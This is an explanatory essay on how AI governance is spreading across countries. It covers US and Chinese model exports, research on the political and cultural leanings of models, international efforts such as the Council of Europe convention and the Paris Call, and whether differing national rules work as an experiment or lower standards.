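Many countries will import AI systems before passing any law on AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, which include chips, data systems, models, security and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and federal agencies can support them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

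Chinese developers have gained much of their foreign reach by letting people download their models for free. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) reports downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for open models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads and American models for about 16%. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because an automated system may download the same model many times. Governments use Chinese models too. In November 2025, Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its South-East Asian language model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

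An American package suits a ministry with few engineers because it includes a working system and technical support. The supplier and the US government keep some control over the system through updates, contracts and export licences. Nobody in China can switch off a Chinese model once a ministry has downloaded it, but the ministry needs its own staff and chips to run it, and the chips may well be American.

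A hospital in Nairobi does not import Chinese law by using Qwen, or American law by buying AI from Microsoft. If it runs Qwen on its own servers, it does not have to register with Chinese regulators, and if it buys from Microsoft, it is still under Kenyan law. In both cases, it does import the developer's choices about how the model answers.

### Whether models have national leanings

Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refuse far more political questions than American ones, and the answers the models do give also differ. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked more than 15 models to describe about 4,000 political figures, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. This is a better design than asking models for their opinions, which developers often train them not to give. On average, Western models described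 figures associated with human rights and equality more favourably, and Chinese models did the same for supporters of a strong state role in the economy. Western models also differed considerably among themselves, so nationality is only part of the explanation.

A model's answers can also depend on the language it is used in. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's Ernie psychological tests in English and Chinese. In Chinese, both models put more weight than in English on a person's ties to others and on the context of events. If a government tests an American model in English and then buys it for Chinese speakers, they may therefore get rather different answers from the ones its officials saw.

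American models have cultural leanings too. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Tao and colleagues (2024) put ten questions from international values surveys to five versions of GPT and compared the answers with survey data from 107 countries and territories. By default, the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's survey results in 71 to 81% of cases.

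These leanings can affect users. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. People who had the assistant were more likely to argue for its side, and in a survey afterwards their own views had shifted the same way. The experiment was one short task on a subject few people feel strongly about, so it does not show that a ministry's chatbot could change a country's politics.

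Users of open-weight models can correct some of a model's political leanings by retraining it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. But Perplexity knew which subjects to look for. To find less obvious leanings, a government would have to test the model in the country's own languages, and on its history and border disputes, before putting it in schools.

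### Four international efforts

| Effort | Who has joined | What binds them |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 20 countries and the EU have signed, including the US, UK and Japan; only the EU has ratified | A treaty, but not yet in force in October 2026 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | The dialogue is open to all 193 UN members | Nothing; they produce discussion and evidence |
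| World AI Cooperation Organization | 37 countries had signed by the end of July 2026, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Vietnam | A founding agreement on its aims and its seat in Shanghai |
| Paris Call | Nine governments, including France, Britain and Japan; companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Political promises without deadlines or penalties |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention for signature in September 2024. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from the Council's members, according to Eunews. The EU is not a member, so its ratification in May 2026 counts towards the five but not the three.

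Even if the convention enters into force, it would leave governments a good deal of freedom in how they regulate private companies. They can apply its principles to companies directly or take other appropriate measures. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU will rely on its AI Act.

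The UN has the widest membership but the least authority. About 1,500 delegates attended its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, where a panel of 40 independent experts presented an assessment of AI's opportunities and risks (Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026)). The next dialogue is in New York in May 2027.

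On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A year is very short for a treaty. The EU took about three years to pass the AI Act, even though its members already share a parliament and a court. But a year might be enough to agree on a short list of common tests.

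Many governments at the summit also wanted access to computing power. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give countries a basic level of it, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A country without computing power cannot build models or test the ones it buys, so it may care more about access than about rules for frontier developers.

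China's organisation appeals to this concern. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports eight more signatures two weeks later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent body that promotes cooperation and "beneficial, safe and fair" AI, and does not mention any duty to adopt Chinese rules. Georgia has signed both this agreement and the European convention, which suggests that some governments see little need to choose between them.

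The Paris Call of 9 November is the only one of the four efforts that companies have signed. Six governments signed on the day, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists three more a day later: Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. In it, frontier developers promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. They also promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate".

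According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, and the French safety group CeSIA objected that it lacks teeth. Its strongest sentence commits signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the promise has little effect in a country without such standards.

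### National narratives and shared problems

Some researchers doubt that agreements like these can bring the models together. *How national narratives drive AI policy* (Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues, 2026) argues that American, Chinese and European policies reflect national narratives, the stories people tell about their history and about what government should do with technology. Different narratives lead governments to see different benefits and dangers in the same system, which creates tension between pairs of countries and makes wider agreements harder to reach.

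Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, compared such stories in 81 official documents from 2016 to mid-2023. In the American story, the United States must defend its lead against China. In the Chinese story, China is a rising nation that becomes a global AI superpower by 2030. In the EU's story, trustworthy AI is Europe's trademark, and there can be other leaders.

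Narratives probably help explain why governments justify their policies as they do, but they explain the policies themselves less well. The American narrative of a race with China stayed much the same when President Trump abolished the safety reports that President Biden had required from developers. A country can also have several narratives at once. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes two that conflict in the United States, one about slowing AI down through global cooperation and one about beating China.

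There is also some convergence. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) covers 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union. These bodies disagree about methods but share many aims, such as accountability and data protection. The South-East Asian association ASEAN and the African Union both want transparency, for example, but ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms.

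Turobov calls such methods functionally equivalent and thinks countries can cooperate on that basis without adopting the same rules. But documents show only what each method is supposed to achieve. A notice that AI was involved is not equivalent to an explanation if the cashier from the earlier examples cannot appeal without the explanation.

National laws offer firmer evidence. The EU, China and South Korea all require labels on some AI-generated content. China has banned virtual partners for minors, California and New York have restricted companion chatbots for children, and the European Commission has proposed restricting them too. Governments as different as those of the UK, the US and Japan want to examine frontier models before release. Most of these rules appeared within about two years and without a treaty, so shared problems explain them better than the spread of one model does.

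Similar rules can still serve different purposes. A European newspaper can use a hidden label to check whether a picture is real, while a Chinese official can use one to find the service that produced a forbidden picture. Yang and colleagues see narrow technical areas as the most practical place to cooperate. A shared test for whether a model can break into a power grid seems a good candidate, because Washington and Beijing could both want the result without changing what they say about AI.

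### Experiment or falling standards

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues in *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* that waiting for global governance is futile. AI's effects on people depend on how banks, hospitals and cities use it, which differs from place to place. Variety in governance can then work as an experiment, with Japan trying guidance and the EU trying legal duties.

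But different national rules only work as an experiment if they produce results. Colorado replaced its rules on hiring tools, and the EU postponed its own, before anyone could measure their effect. Countries also have to measure the same things, because a country that records no wrongful rejections will look better than one that records them all.

The opposing fear is that countries will compete for investment by weakening their rules. Corporate taxes show that this can happen. According to the OECD, the average statutory rate across the countries it tracks fell from about 28% in 2000 to about 21% in the early 2020s. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum of 15% for large multinationals, which left each country free to charge more. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American groups from the main rules. A common minimum for AI could be just as hard to keep if the country with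 the most important AI companies wanted an exemption.

The evidence on whether competition between countries weakens AI rules is mixed. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* points out that the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties after pressure from large technology companies, and that the US commerce secretary had linked tariff relief to changes in Europe's digital rules. But the technical standards were also late, so the EU might have delayed the duties anyway. Japan is adding penalties, and American states have been tightening their chatbot laws. Competition seems most likely to weaken rules that are expensive for companies and that no vocal group, such as parents, is demanding.

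### What to watch for

| Evidence | Would favour one model spreading | Would favour several lasting |
|---|---|---|
| New laws | More countries require checks like the EU's before sale, and enforce them | Countries borrow risk categories but keep their own duties and penalties |
| Products | Developers apply one country's rules to a single worldwide version | Developers keep separate versions for each market |
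| Technology | Most ministries depend on suppliers from one country | Ministries switch between American, Chinese and local models |
| Institutions | The United States and China accept the same binding duties | Countries join several bodies and ratify little |

To tell whether variety in national rules is working as an experiment or lowering standards, researchers could record the date of each rule change, the evidence officials published for it, and what competing countries had done in the previous six months. Simply counting laws would not show this. Brazil would be learning from Europe if it waited for the first results on European hiring tools and copied only the duties that had reduced bias. But if the EU postponed those duties again soon after a tariff threat, with the technical standards finished and no new evidence, it would be hard to call that an experiment.
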